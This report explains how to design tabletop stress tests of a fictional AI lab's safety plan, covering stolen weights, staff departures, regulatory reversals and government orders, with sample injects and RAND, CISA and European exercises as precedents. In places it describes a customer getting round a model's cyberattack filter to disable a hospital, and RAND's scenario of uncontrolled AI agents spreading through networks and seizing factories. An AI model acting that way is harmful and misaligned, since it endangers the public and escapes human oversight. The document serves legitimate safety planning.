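RAND knew of one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably a second. In February 2023 Meta shared LLaMA with approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of a customer had leaked one of its models. The people who passed on these weights had received them legitimately, so nobody had to break in. Both leaks became known quickly because the weights were public.

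Those leaks are therefore a good guide to what a careless or defiant insider might do, but not to secret theft. RAND reports that most advanced, persistent intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many of its experts said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. So the apparent lack of a newer leak on the scale of LLaMA's is weak evidence that no theft has occurred.

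Northmoor's scale for S2 runs from a warning after four hours to one after three weeks. That seems reasonable for criminals, who reveal themselves by using the model, but it is much too short for a state that keeps quiet. To cover that case, the designer could open a separate exercise with the news that somebody copied a Northmoor model two years ago. The stolen model might hardly matter any more, but the managers would have to ask whether the thief still has access and has been copying every model since.

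**A suspected loss is usually a better test than a certain one.** If Northmoor's staff know that the weights are gone, they can follow the relevant part of the plan, but if they only suspect it, somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough to act on, and a manager who wants to wait for the investigation will sound very reasonable.

Suppose the investigation takes three days, during which thieves would do $10 million of damage if they have the weights. Suppose also that warning the hosting companies now would prevent the damage and would cost $100,000. If *p* is the probability that the weights are gone, the warning is worth its cost when

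*p* × $10,000,000 > $100,000

which means any probability above 1 percent. If shutting down every server with the weights on it costs $3 million and has the same benefit, that is worthwhile only above 30 percent. A security team that puts the odds at 20 percent should send the warning and leave the servers on. The real numbers would be guesses, but a plan in which every step waits for a confirmed theft is clearly wrong about the cheap ones.

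Northmoor's options depend on whether the stolen weights become public. While a single criminal group has them, Northmoor can try to get the machines that run them shut down. According to NTIA, a US government agency that studied open weights, large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal measures such as takedown requests have a better chance of working. Once the weights are public, there are too many copies to track down, but Northmoor no longer has to convince anyone that the theft happened, and defenders everywhere can study the model. For a one-day exercise, a secret theft gives the players more to do.

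### Why nobody can undo the loss

A lab can't take back stolen weights. Even if the police seize a machine with a copy on it, nobody can prove that there isn't another. After other shocks, a lab can put a withdrawn model back on sale, hire a new safety officer or challenge a government order in court.

Thieves need little besides the weights to run a stolen model. RAND lists computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, which they might be able to infer from the weights. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The owner's monitoring and restrictions no longer apply to the stolen copy.

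RAND's report is about preventing theft. It describes planning for the harm after a theft as important but outside its scope. A stress test with S2 starts after the theft, so it should be especially useful for a plan that covers security at length but only briefly covers what follows a breach.

In Northmoor's plan, the managers promised to delete the weights of any model too dangerous to keep. Doing so after a theft would be harmful, because the thieves would have the only copy and Northmoor's staff would lose their best way to find out what the thieves can do with it. Players who are under pressure and want to be seen following the plan might well delete the weights anyway.

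A stolen model soon stops being special. At the doubling rate since 2023, new models after one year can handle tasks about seven times as long, and the open model R1 matched a leading model within months. How much the damage fades depends on the ability. Stolen hacking skills lose much of their value once potential victims have repaired the flaws the model can exploit, but instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous even when better models exist. After a theft like Northmoor's, the staff can probably do the most good by helping other companies make those repairs before the thieves reach them.

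A weak version of S2 avoids all of this because the police find the engineer's laptop on the second day, the file turns out to be unreadable, or the stolen model is three years old. Any of these could happen, but the exercise then ends with the loss undone.

Loss of know-how should be a separate shock. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that a lab's methods are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that someone can pass some of them on in a short conversation. After such a leak, there would be no file to trace or machine to switch off. The specification for S2 should therefore say that the thieves took only the weights.

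### Two finished specifications

Northmoor's designer now writes down both shocks at level 2, where each exercise will start.

**S1: capability jump**

- *Ability:* turning known flaws into working attacks without human help. The model is no better than before at finding flaws.
- *Size:* six months ahead of trend, at the rate of March 2024 to October 2025.
- *Lab:* Northmoor. Its previous model lacks the ability.
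- *Discovery:* an outside security firm reports it twelve days after release. Northmoor's staff had tested an earlier version for the full eight weeks.
- *Clauses under test:* testing before release, and withdrawal within a day.
- *Fixed for the day:* a new evaluation takes at least a week, and programs that the model has already written keep running.

**S2: loss of weights**

- *Model:* the one now on sale, which is as dangerous as the model in S1, although Northmoor's tests missed it.
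- *Holder:* a criminal group that bought the weights, and nothing else, from a Northmoor engineer.
- *Certainty:* suspected at first, and certain six hours later.
- *Delay:* the first warning comes 48 hours after copying began.
- *Publicity:* none. The only known copy is on one rented machine.
- *Clauses under test:* sole possession and deletion of the weights, withdrawal, and reporting.
- *Fixed for the day:* the hosting company can switch the machine off, but nobody can prove that there is no other copy.

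Small edits to these lines change the test. For example, if Northmoor's previous model also turns out to have the ability, S1 becomes a case of late discovery, and the managers no longer have a safe model to put back on sale.

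## Specifying staff departures and regulatory reversals

"The safety officer and both deputies resign" (S3) is as underspecified as "thieves copy the weights" was. Players will want to know whether the three have already left the building, whether they would answer a call tonight and what they have told the press. For a departure, the designer specifies who leaves, how many go, how much notice they give, whether they leave in protest and whether a rival has hired them. For a change in the law (S4) or a government order (S6), the designer specifies the kind of change, how long Northmoor has to comply, which of its other duties still apply and how clear the new rule is.

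### What a lab loses when someone leaves

When a staff member leaves, a lab can lose knowledge, the authority to stop a release, or the public's trust. If a well-known safety chief resigns in protest and the players then do badly, nobody can tell which loss was responsible. That matters because the remedies differ. Good notes help with lost knowledge and a clear line of succession helps with lost authority, but neither does much to restore trust.

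Some recent departures come fairly close to isolating one loss. David Robinson, who quit OpenAI in 2026 after three and a half years, had written the safety reports behind 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). A successor can read those reports but probably won't learn from them which tests he had come to distrust. (He also criticised the company's culture in The Atlantic, so OpenAI may have lost some trust as well.)

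When Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July 2026, the issue was his replacement's authority. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that Saachi Jain would stand in for him and that the safety teams would now answer to Mia Glaese, whose new job covers both research and safety. OpenAI therefore had someone in the post, but a stand-in might hesitate to block a release that her superior wants, or she might be as firm as anyone, and we can't tell which from an organisation chart.

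The resignation of Jacob Coxon from Anthropic in September 2026 mostly affected trust. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had worked there for only four months, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that he belonged to the team that trains new models. Anthropic could presumably carry out its safety plan as well after he left as before. But his post saying that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade drew more than 115 million views. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety but was worried about what competition would lead it to do later.

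An employee who stayed may have done the most to spread the alarm. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that the warning became far more explosive when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #81* that AI companies' chief executives then drew still more attention to the risk by calling for a slowdown. A designer who wants to test lost trust could therefore use a post from a current employee instead of a resignation.

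Northmoor's designer can test each loss separately:

| Loss | How to test it alone | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A deputy takes over with full powers, but nobody can contact the person who left | What the deputy has to work out again |
| Authority | The person who left answers every question but can't give orders | How long it takes until somebody else orders the withdrawal |
| Trust | A researcher with no part in the plan resigns and accuses Northmoor in public | How much of the managers' day goes on answering journalists and worried staff |

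Trust matters to the plan because Northmoor's warnings to hosting companies and other labs only work if people believe them. An exercise can't measure this trust well because the control team plays the outsiders, so it would mostly be measuring its own guess about how suspicious they are. Lost trust can also cause more departures. *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that Coxon called on other staff to rethink their work, and *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that two current employees publicly agreed with him.

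### How many leave, and how suddenly

The largest threatened departure so far came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Over the next few days the company had two interim chief executives, and more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. Hardly anyone left, so the threat alone was enough to overturn the board's decision. A withdrawal order could be overturned in a similar way. Northmoor's safety officer might give the order and learn an hour later that half the engineers would rather resign than lose their best product.

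The departures from OpenAI's safety teams in 2024 involved fewer people. In May, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the team researching how to control superintelligent AI, left in the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic later that month.

At Elon Musk's company xAI, people left in larger numbers but more quietly. Nolan (2026) reported in February that the company had lost two co-founders and at least six other researchers within a few weeks. One of the co-founders, Jimmy Ba, had led research and safety. His farewell was friendly, and Musk presented the exits as part of a reorganisation to speed up the company's work, according to eWeek's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger*. The Decoder (2026) reported that six of the twelve founders had left by then, and Briefly's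 *All 11 xAI co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI company* later reported that Musk was the only founder left.

Departures can also cluster across companies. Mrinank Sharma, who headed Anthropic's safeguards work, announced on 9 February that he was leaving that day, according to Northeast Herald's *'World in peril'*. That same week, an OpenAI researcher left over ethical concerns while the company dismantled its mission alignment team, Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported. The same news may alarm people at several labs, so a designer shouldn't treat three resignations as independent events.

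These cases help calibrate the S3 ladder. The departures of Sutskever and Leike are a fair precedent for Level 2, in which the safety officer and both deputies leave in one week. None of the cases is a precedent for Level 3, in which half the safety team leaves in a week, since xAI took far longer to lose half its founders. The only precedent for Level 4, in which 80 percent leave, is the threat of departures in 2023. The reports don't describe how any safety plan performed after people left, so they can guide the size and speed of S3 but not estimates of its effects.

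The amount of notice makes a large difference. In a weak version of S3, the safety officer announces in March that she will retire in June and trains her successor in between. Sharma's colleagues may have known earlier, but the designer can reasonably give the players no notice.

Why people leave and where they go matter too. Someone who left in protest may refuse to help, or may be worried enough about the danger to answer at midnight. Someone who joined a rival probably can't discuss Northmoor's models, but she knows whom to call at both companies, which could help if Northmoor needs to warn the rival about a theft.

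### Removing a role without warning

American bank regulators have long recommended that bank staff take at least two consecutive weeks off each year, partly because some frauds need daily attention and come to light when the fraudster is away. These absences also show which jobs nobody else can do, although staff know the dates and can prepare. A simulated absence that tests a safety plan should be unannounced, so that the safety officer can't write a thorough handover note beforehand.

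The test takes an hour or two:

1. The designer lists every role that the plan needs on the first day, including the ones it doesn't mention, such as whoever reads incoming warnings.
2. The players start work on an ordinary scenario with everyone present.
3. After half an hour, the control team hands one person a card saying that they have left the company. They stop talking, hand over nothing and go to another room. Their logins and passwords leave with them.
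4. The control team records when somebody notices, when somebody takes over, and which tasks simply stop.
5. In the other room, the person who "left" writes down every question they expect their colleagues to be stuck on.

The last step usually costs nothing and gives Northmoor a list of what to put in writing. The control team must be able to bring the person back immediately if a real emergency begins.

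Suppose that eight roles matter on the first day and two of them have no substitute. A single test that removes one role at random has a 25 percent chance of finding one of the two. Four tests that each remove a different role at random have a 79 percent chance of finding at least one, because only 15 of the 70 possible sets of four roles miss both. Testing all eight is certain to find both, so it is better to cover the whole list over a year and randomize only the order.

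Removing one role at a time misses cases where two people are each other's only substitute. At Northmoor, each of the two deputies may assume the other knows how to reach the hosting companies. A final test that removes the safety officer and one deputy would show this.

### Five ways the rules can change

Laws and government demands can change in several ways, which affect Northmoor's plan differently:

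| Kind of change | Real case | Effect on Northmoor's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | Executive Order 14110, January 2025 | The reporting clause has no deadline left (S4) |
| Delay | EU rules for high-risk AI systems, July 2026 | None, unless the plan relies on the old date |
| Pre-emption by a higher authority | US federal moves against state AI laws, since December 2025 | Like repeal, but in every state at once |
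| Sudden new duty | US limits on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Northmoor must restrict a model that its own tests cleared |
| Demand that conflicts with the plan | The Pentagon's demand to Anthropic, February 2026 | The safety officer no longer decides (S6) |

The simplest case was the repeal of President Biden's executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). The order required the Commerce Department to have developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and it remains revoked. There was no formal notice, but his party's platform had promised the repeal six months earlier. A scale of "days of notice", like the one for S4, therefore has to define whether notice begins when a repeal is promised or when it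 is signed.

The EU's delay was not certain until late in the process. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the European Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, but the amending law only came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or policing, were due to begin. Stand-alone systems of this kind now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. If the law had taken effect a week later, a company that had trusted the proposal and stopped preparing would have been unready when the duties began.

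"The EU delays its AI Act" would still be a weak shock for Northmoor. The incident-reporting duties for general-purpose models are separate, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, states that they rolled back nothing already in force. The amendments also gave the EU's AI Office more power over companies like Northmoor and banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Those bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

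Pre-emption is the most likely route to S4, but it has made little progress. After attempts in Congress to override state AI laws failed, an executive order of 11 December 2025 directed federal agencies to act against those laws (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*). The Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law, and a bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 would temporarily override some state laws, according to Pillsbury. A president can't repeal a state's law by order, so Northmoor would still have to report incidents to California. Even if Congress overrode the states, Northmoor would still have to report to the EU if it sells there. The specification for S4 must therefore state whether Northmoor sells in the EU, or a player will resolve the exercise by choosing to report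 there.

### When a government demand conflicts with the plan

S6, the order to remove a safeguard and keep quiet about it, may sound far-fetched. But both halves have precedents.

Anthropic's contracts with the US Defense Department barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the following dates from the court's opinion. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" by the 27th. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

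The three-day deadline matches level 2 of the S6 ladder, which gives Northmoor 72 hours. S6 is harsher in other ways. The Pentagon wanted different contract terms, so Anthropic could refuse and accept the commercial damage. It could also argue its case in public. A British case is a better precedent for the secrecy in S6. The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to create a way into customers' encrypted backups, under a law that forbids companies to reveal such orders. In response, Apple withdrew its strongest encryption from British customers.

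Nobody could have told Anthropic in February whether the government was acting lawfully, and the courts still disagree. In August, a federal judge in California found that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a case about a different rule that the Pentagon had used for the same purpose (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

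On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it.

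The company had three days to decide, and nine months later it still had no final answer on the law. S6 is more realistic if two lawyers disagree about whether the order is legal. The scenario is weaker if Northmoor's chief lawyer announces at ten o'clock that the order is illegal, because everyone then relaxes.

### Testing tighter rules as well as looser ones

In January 2026, someone designing a stress test who followed American AI policy would probably have tested only looser rules. According to PYMNTS, the administration had spent the previous year keeping the federal government out of the AI industry and trying to stop the states from regulating it, but then abruptly changed course when powerful new models arrived.

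The order that Trump signed on 2 June still looked mild. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lets developers voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Under the order's text, this part does not authorize mandatory licensing.

The Al Habtoor Research Centre dates the break with the voluntary approach to 12 June, ten days later. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a chaotic federal ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic then had to take offline. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted.

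Commentators disagree about whether these measures amount to licensing. Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully impose a licensing scheme without a statute, and that courts would immediately stop any attempt. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from think tanks on the right and the left, both conclude that labs now need approval in practice. These views are compatible because an unlawful demand can still determine what a lab does in a critical week.

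CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the government finished its framework for the scheme in August but didn't publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered. A designer can use this directly by telling players that a new rule applies to "advanced" models and letting them find out that nobody will define "advanced".

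Looser and tighter rules also test different parts of a plan. The repeal of a reporting law matters only at the next incident, so an exercise on S4 has to include one to test whether Northmoor's managers warn anybody when no law requires it. A tighter rule requires action at once, so an exercise on one tests whether the managers can comply without causing problems elsewhere.

Even a rule meant to improve safety can make a safety plan fail. Northmoor's managers know how to withdraw a model from everyone within a day, but their plan doesn't cover a ban that applies only to foreigners, and they may not know which customers are foreigners. If the ban also covers staff, it could lock out the only engineer on duty who can switch off the servers. Withdrawing the model from everyone would be simpler, but American customers would lose it too.

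### Do exercises really leave these shocks out?

They might do so for two reasons. A resignation in protest implies that the managers did something wrong, so it embarrasses the sponsor as much as S6 does. A repealed law lacks drama, since most people learn of it from a press release.

Published material has a gap in its coverage of staff departures and regulatory reversals. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) lists likely AI crises, including engineered pathogens, coups, misdirected weapons and a simultaneous failure of the major AI providers, but not the loss of key staff or a change of law. The US cybersecurity agency CISA ran two AI tabletop exercises with companies in 2024, and both simulated a cybersecurity incident. The scenario library by Mengesha and colleagues has no category of events that would lead to a resignation.

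Embarrassment doesn't explain these omissions very well, though. All of this material was for people concerned with harm to the public or to computer systems, and a lab safety officer's resignation is neither. Embarrassment would matter most in labs' own exercises, but labs publish so little about these that outsiders can't check whether they leave out departures. The best evidence is indirect, namely that lab managers have the same incentive to soften a test as the banks Barr worried about.

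The new laws in this literature follow disasters. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that crises often lead to new rules, as Chernobyl did for nuclear safety and the 2008 financial crisis did for banks. The executives in Curi's report were likewise preparing for laws that might follow a catastrophe. The literature seems to lack scenarios in which the law changes before any disaster, while the lab is following its plan.

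The objection that these shocks are dull is weaker since Coxon's post. If a sponsor finds a resignation in protest too embarrassing, the designer can have the safety officer and her deputies leave for better-paid jobs instead. The exercise still tests the loss of their knowledge and authority, and leaves out only the effect on trust.

### Finished specifications for S3 and S6

S3 isn't among the four shocks in Northmoor's full exercise, so the designer specifies it as a two-hour test for another day. Both specifications are at level 2.

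**S3: departures**

- *Who:* the safety officer and both deputies, out of a safety team of 20.
- *Notice:* none. Northmoor closes their accounts the same morning.
- *Reason:* a rival has hired them. They don't criticise Northmoor in public.
- *Contact:* nobody can reach them for the first hour. In the second hour they answer questions but can't give orders.
- *What makes it urgent:* ten minutes after they leave, an outside firm reports that the model on sale is dangerous.
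- *Clause under test:* "The safety officer, or one of her two deputies, orders the withdrawal of a model."
- *Fixed for the day:* none of the three comes back.

If the players order the withdrawal soon after the second hour begins, they had probably lacked knowledge until then. If they have all the answers and still nobody gives the order, the problem is authority.

**S6: government order**

- *Kind:* a demand that conflicts with the plan, from a defence agency that uses Northmoor's model.
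- *Demand:* remove the filter that stops the model from writing working cyberattacks, for the agency and its contractors.
- *Time allowed:* 72 hours from nine o'clock. The exercise covers the first eight.
- *Secrecy:* at one o'clock, a second order forbids Northmoor to discuss the filter with anyone except its lawyers.
- *Incident:* at two o'clock, staff learn that a customer has got round the filter and shut down a hospital's computers, which puts patients' lives at risk. State law requires a report within 24 hours.
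- *Clarity:* one lawyer thinks the orders are binding, and another thinks they are unlawful. No court will rule before the deadline.
- *Clauses under test:* holding back a model until its safeguards are ready, the safety officer's power to withdraw it, and reporting.
- *Fixed for the day:* the agency answers questions but won't extend the deadline.

The exercise includes the hospital so that the ban on reporting has consequences for the players that day. Without the hospital, they could accept the ban, promise to consult more lawyers and do nothing more.

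## Turning shocks into events that players face

In the specification for S2, an engineer has sold Northmoor's weights to criminals. The control team knows this from the start, but the players shouldn't learn it until three in the afternoon. At nine they get a report of traffic that could equally be from an ordinary backup. The designer has to decide who receives that report, how much it reveals and what the players ought to do about it.

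### The master scenario events list

Emergency planners record such decisions in a *master scenario events list*, a timeline of what the control team will tell the players and what it expects them to do. In the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program*, each entry has ten fields: a number, the time in the scenario, the type of event, the channel (such as a phone call), the sender, the recipient, the message, the expected response, the related exercise objective, and notes. The programme's manual dates from January 2020, but the programme is still active. Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) records that the government invited comments on the programme's paperwork in June 2026.

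An entry can be an inject, an *expected action* or a *contingency inject*. An expected action is something the players should do unprompted by a certain time. If they don't, the control team can deliver a contingency inject, a piece of news held in reserve to give them another chance to act.

For a stress test, the designer can use the objective field to state the assumption that the entry tests. An entry that tests no assumption is probably only there for atmosphere. A *Master Scenario Events List (MSEL) Inject Form* from Massachusetts also has separate boxes for the expected and actual time, and the gap between them can be one of the most useful results of the exercise. If the designer expected a phone call at 9:30 and the players made it at 11:45, the plan is more than two hours slower than its writers thought.

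The manual associates these lists with exercises in which people act in real time. For a tabletop exercise, it recommends a briefing document for the players and a guide for the discussion facilitator. In practice, the lists are also used for tabletops. O'Reilly's *Sample Zero Trust Master Scenario Events List*, for example, is for a cybersecurity tabletop. Northmoor should use a timed list even if its players only talk. A player can say "We'd call the hosting company" without anyone discovering that the call would take five hours because no one has the number.

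### Four entries for the stolen weights

S2 starts at level 2, 48 hours after the copying began. If play opens at nine on a Wednesday morning, the thieves began on Monday at nine, had the whole file by one on Wednesday morning and will have a running model by one that afternoon. The designer records these facts in what the manual calls the *ground truth*, the details that must stay the same throughout the exercise. The main entries follow from them:

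| Time | From | To | Content | Expected response | Assumption tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Automatic traffic monitor | Security analyst on duty | In two days, 1,000 gigabytes left the weights store for an outside address. The log calls it a backup. | The analyst tells the head of security, who asks the company hosting that address to switch the machine off. | A2: only Northmoor holds the weights |
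| 10:30 | Duty manager at the hosting company | Head of security | He won't cut off a paying customer on a suspicion. He wants a signed letter and a promise to cover any losses. | Somebody with the authority to do so signs before 13:00. | A3: someone is there to decide |
| 14:00 | Outside security firm | Customer support | Somebody is turning published flaws into working attacks on the firm's clients, and the code looks like the work of Northmoor's newest model. | Support passes this on at once. The safety officer withdraws the model, and staff warn likely victims and keep pressing the hosting company. | A6: withdrawal ends the danger |
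| 15:00 | A Northmoor engineer's lawyer | Northmoor's chief lawyer | Her client copied the weights for people who paid him. He doesn't know if they have made more copies. | Northmoor keeps its own copy as evidence and warns the authorities and other labs, even if no law requires it yet. | A4: reporting rules stay in force |

Two of these entries depend on what the players do. The duty manager can refuse a request only if somebody has made one. If nobody has by 10:15, the control team has a colleague prompt the analyst by asking who owns the outside address, and notes that the players needed the hint. The 14:00 entry works only if the thieves' machine is still on. If the hosting company has already switched it off, the security firm reports instead that its own testers got the model that is on sale to write such attacks. The safety officer still has to decide whether to withdraw the model,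 but the players won't see that withdrawing it does nothing about a stolen copy, so the designer should ask them about that afterwards.

In an ordinary exercise, people practise a plan, so the "expected response" field usually holds what the plan prescribes. In a stress test, the plan may be wrong. For example, deleting dangerous weights, as Northmoor promises to do, is the wrong response after a theft. The table therefore gives the response that would limit the harm, and the designer should record next to it what the plan prescribes. If the two differ, the designer has found a fault in the plan before anyone plays.

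Writing the 10:30 entry also reveals that the plan doesn't say who may promise another company money. The earlier coverage table has no cross for S2 under A3 because the safety officer is still available after a theft, but the plan only gives her the power to withdraw a model. The players have two and a half hours to find someone who can make the promise.

The manual also advises marking every message as part of an exercise. At Northmoor, the number players call for each outsider should ring in the control team's room. Otherwise, players might demand that a real hosting company shut down a real customer. Players need a phrase that means "this is not part of the exercise", in case the traffic monitor reports a real transfer that afternoon.

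### Withholding the cause

Labs mostly keep their own exercises private, so the best-documented examples come from RAND. In its "Day After" exercises, a group spends two hours, without preparation, advising the US president on a crisis that unfolds in two turns. Girven reported that RAND had run 52 of these exercises in a year, on nine scenarios. The total has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

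*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", which RAND ran four times in 2025 with 10 to 16 players each time. In the first turn, the players learn of a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that no one controls, which have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories.

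The players' first-turn plans depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help within days to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it in the same week, so players in all four runs asked for a faster way to identify an attacker. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered.

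The players would have had much less reason to discuss any of this if they had known the cause from the start. But withholding a cause is worthwhile only if different causes call for different actions. To check, the designer can list the possible causes and write the best first step next to each. In S2, if the transfer was a theft, the first step is to call the hosting company, whether the thief is an engineer or a criminal gang, so hiding the thief's identity would add little in the first hours. It is much more useful to hide whether a theft happened at all, because the analyst then has to decide whether to wake somebody over what may be a backup.

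RAND has also used the second turn to introduce a new event instead of an explanation. In "Two Moonshots", which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in another *Infinite Potential* report, players first hear that China will spend $200 billion to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) within a year. AGI is roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Then an American company announces that it has already crossed a threshold it calls AGI and asks for government support. Across six runs, players found that they had to judge whether such technical claims were true. Northmoor could test the same skill by having a rival make an impressive claim that nobody can check before the evening.

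### Taking away the players' leverage

In 2026, RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, ran similar exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 15 to 20 officials in each session played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. Their government had publicly backed and funded the company that built the model, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake.

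In the first turn, the officials had some leverage because there was one company to pressure. The second turn introduced an open-weight rival that anyone could download, with the same abilities and few safeguards. The officials then lost that leverage, because restricting FlowGPT would only send the criminals to the other model.

Unlike the second turn of "Robot Insurgency", which changes what the players know, this one changes what they can do. Changing the players' options is a good way to test a plan with only one strong measure, like Northmoor's. After running S1 and S5 separately, the control team could combine them by announcing the rival's release once the managers have withdrawn their model.

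The officials also asked for thresholds, agreed beforehand, for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. Without these thresholds, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They found it more useful to give the people most exposed specific, practical information than to issue broad warnings or say nothing. That supports adding a task to S2 in which Northmoor's players draft the warning to likely victims instead of just agreeing that somebody should send one.

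The number of players limits what an inject can test. CISA held the first of its two exercises with AI companies in June 2024, bringing together more than 50 experts for four hours. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, they included staff from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir. If everyone had spoken in turn, each person would have had less than five minutes. That is too little time to test anyone's decisions closely, but enough for people to find out whom to call, which an official named as one benefit.

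The second exercise that year was larger still, with more than 90 experts, according to its host, Scale AI. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes the agency's plan to use the lessons from both in a guide to how companies and government should work together on AI security incidents. The agency didn't publish the incident that players faced in the first exercise. Axios calls this standard practice, but outsiders therefore can't judge how hard the test was. A lab that wants credit for its exercises could publish its injects a year later, with the sensitive details removed.

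### Letting the players cause the crisis

In *Intelligence Rising*, a game about a race to build advanced AI, most crises grow out of the players' own moves. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw on 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. In the basic version, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. A turn works like this:

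1. Each team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything its members think of, and divides its research effort among AI technologies.
2. The teams commit to these choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and may keep some of them secret.
3. The facilitator decides what all the actions achieve, using running scores for each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and hacking strength.
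4. The facilitator describes the new state of the world, and the next turn begins.

Theft of model weights or secret methods was among the most common events in these games. Its frequency suggests that players find theft attractive without prompting from a script, although the rules may encourage it by giving every team a score for hacking. A theft chosen by one team is an outside shock to the victim. The facilitators also saw companies stress safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. In many races, the losing side used force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

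The paper acknowledges several limits. Its findings are the recollections of three facilitators who helped design the game and write the paper. They had shared lessons for years, so their accounts aren't independent. They ruled differently on some questions, such as whether a government could nationalise a company, and filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came from circles already interested in AI and its risks. The game is also mainly a teaching tool, so it is better evidence of what players may try than of how often real governments or companies would do it.

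### When to script and when to let people play

In a scripted exercise, the shock and its consequences are the same in every run, so the designer can compare runs. Suppose two teams at Northmoor play S2, and in both runs the thieves start the model at one o'clock and do nothing else. The first team gets the machine switched off at 11:40 and the second at 16:00. The designer can look for the cause of the delay in what the teams did. Perhaps the second team waited for the chief executive to sign the letter.

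Now suppose somebody plays the thieves freely. In the second run, the duty manager at the hosting company tells his customer about the complaint, as a real manager might, and the thief moves the model to another company by eleven. The times from the two runs no longer measure the same thing, but Northmoor has learned that its request can warn the thieves, which the designer hadn't thought to put in the script.

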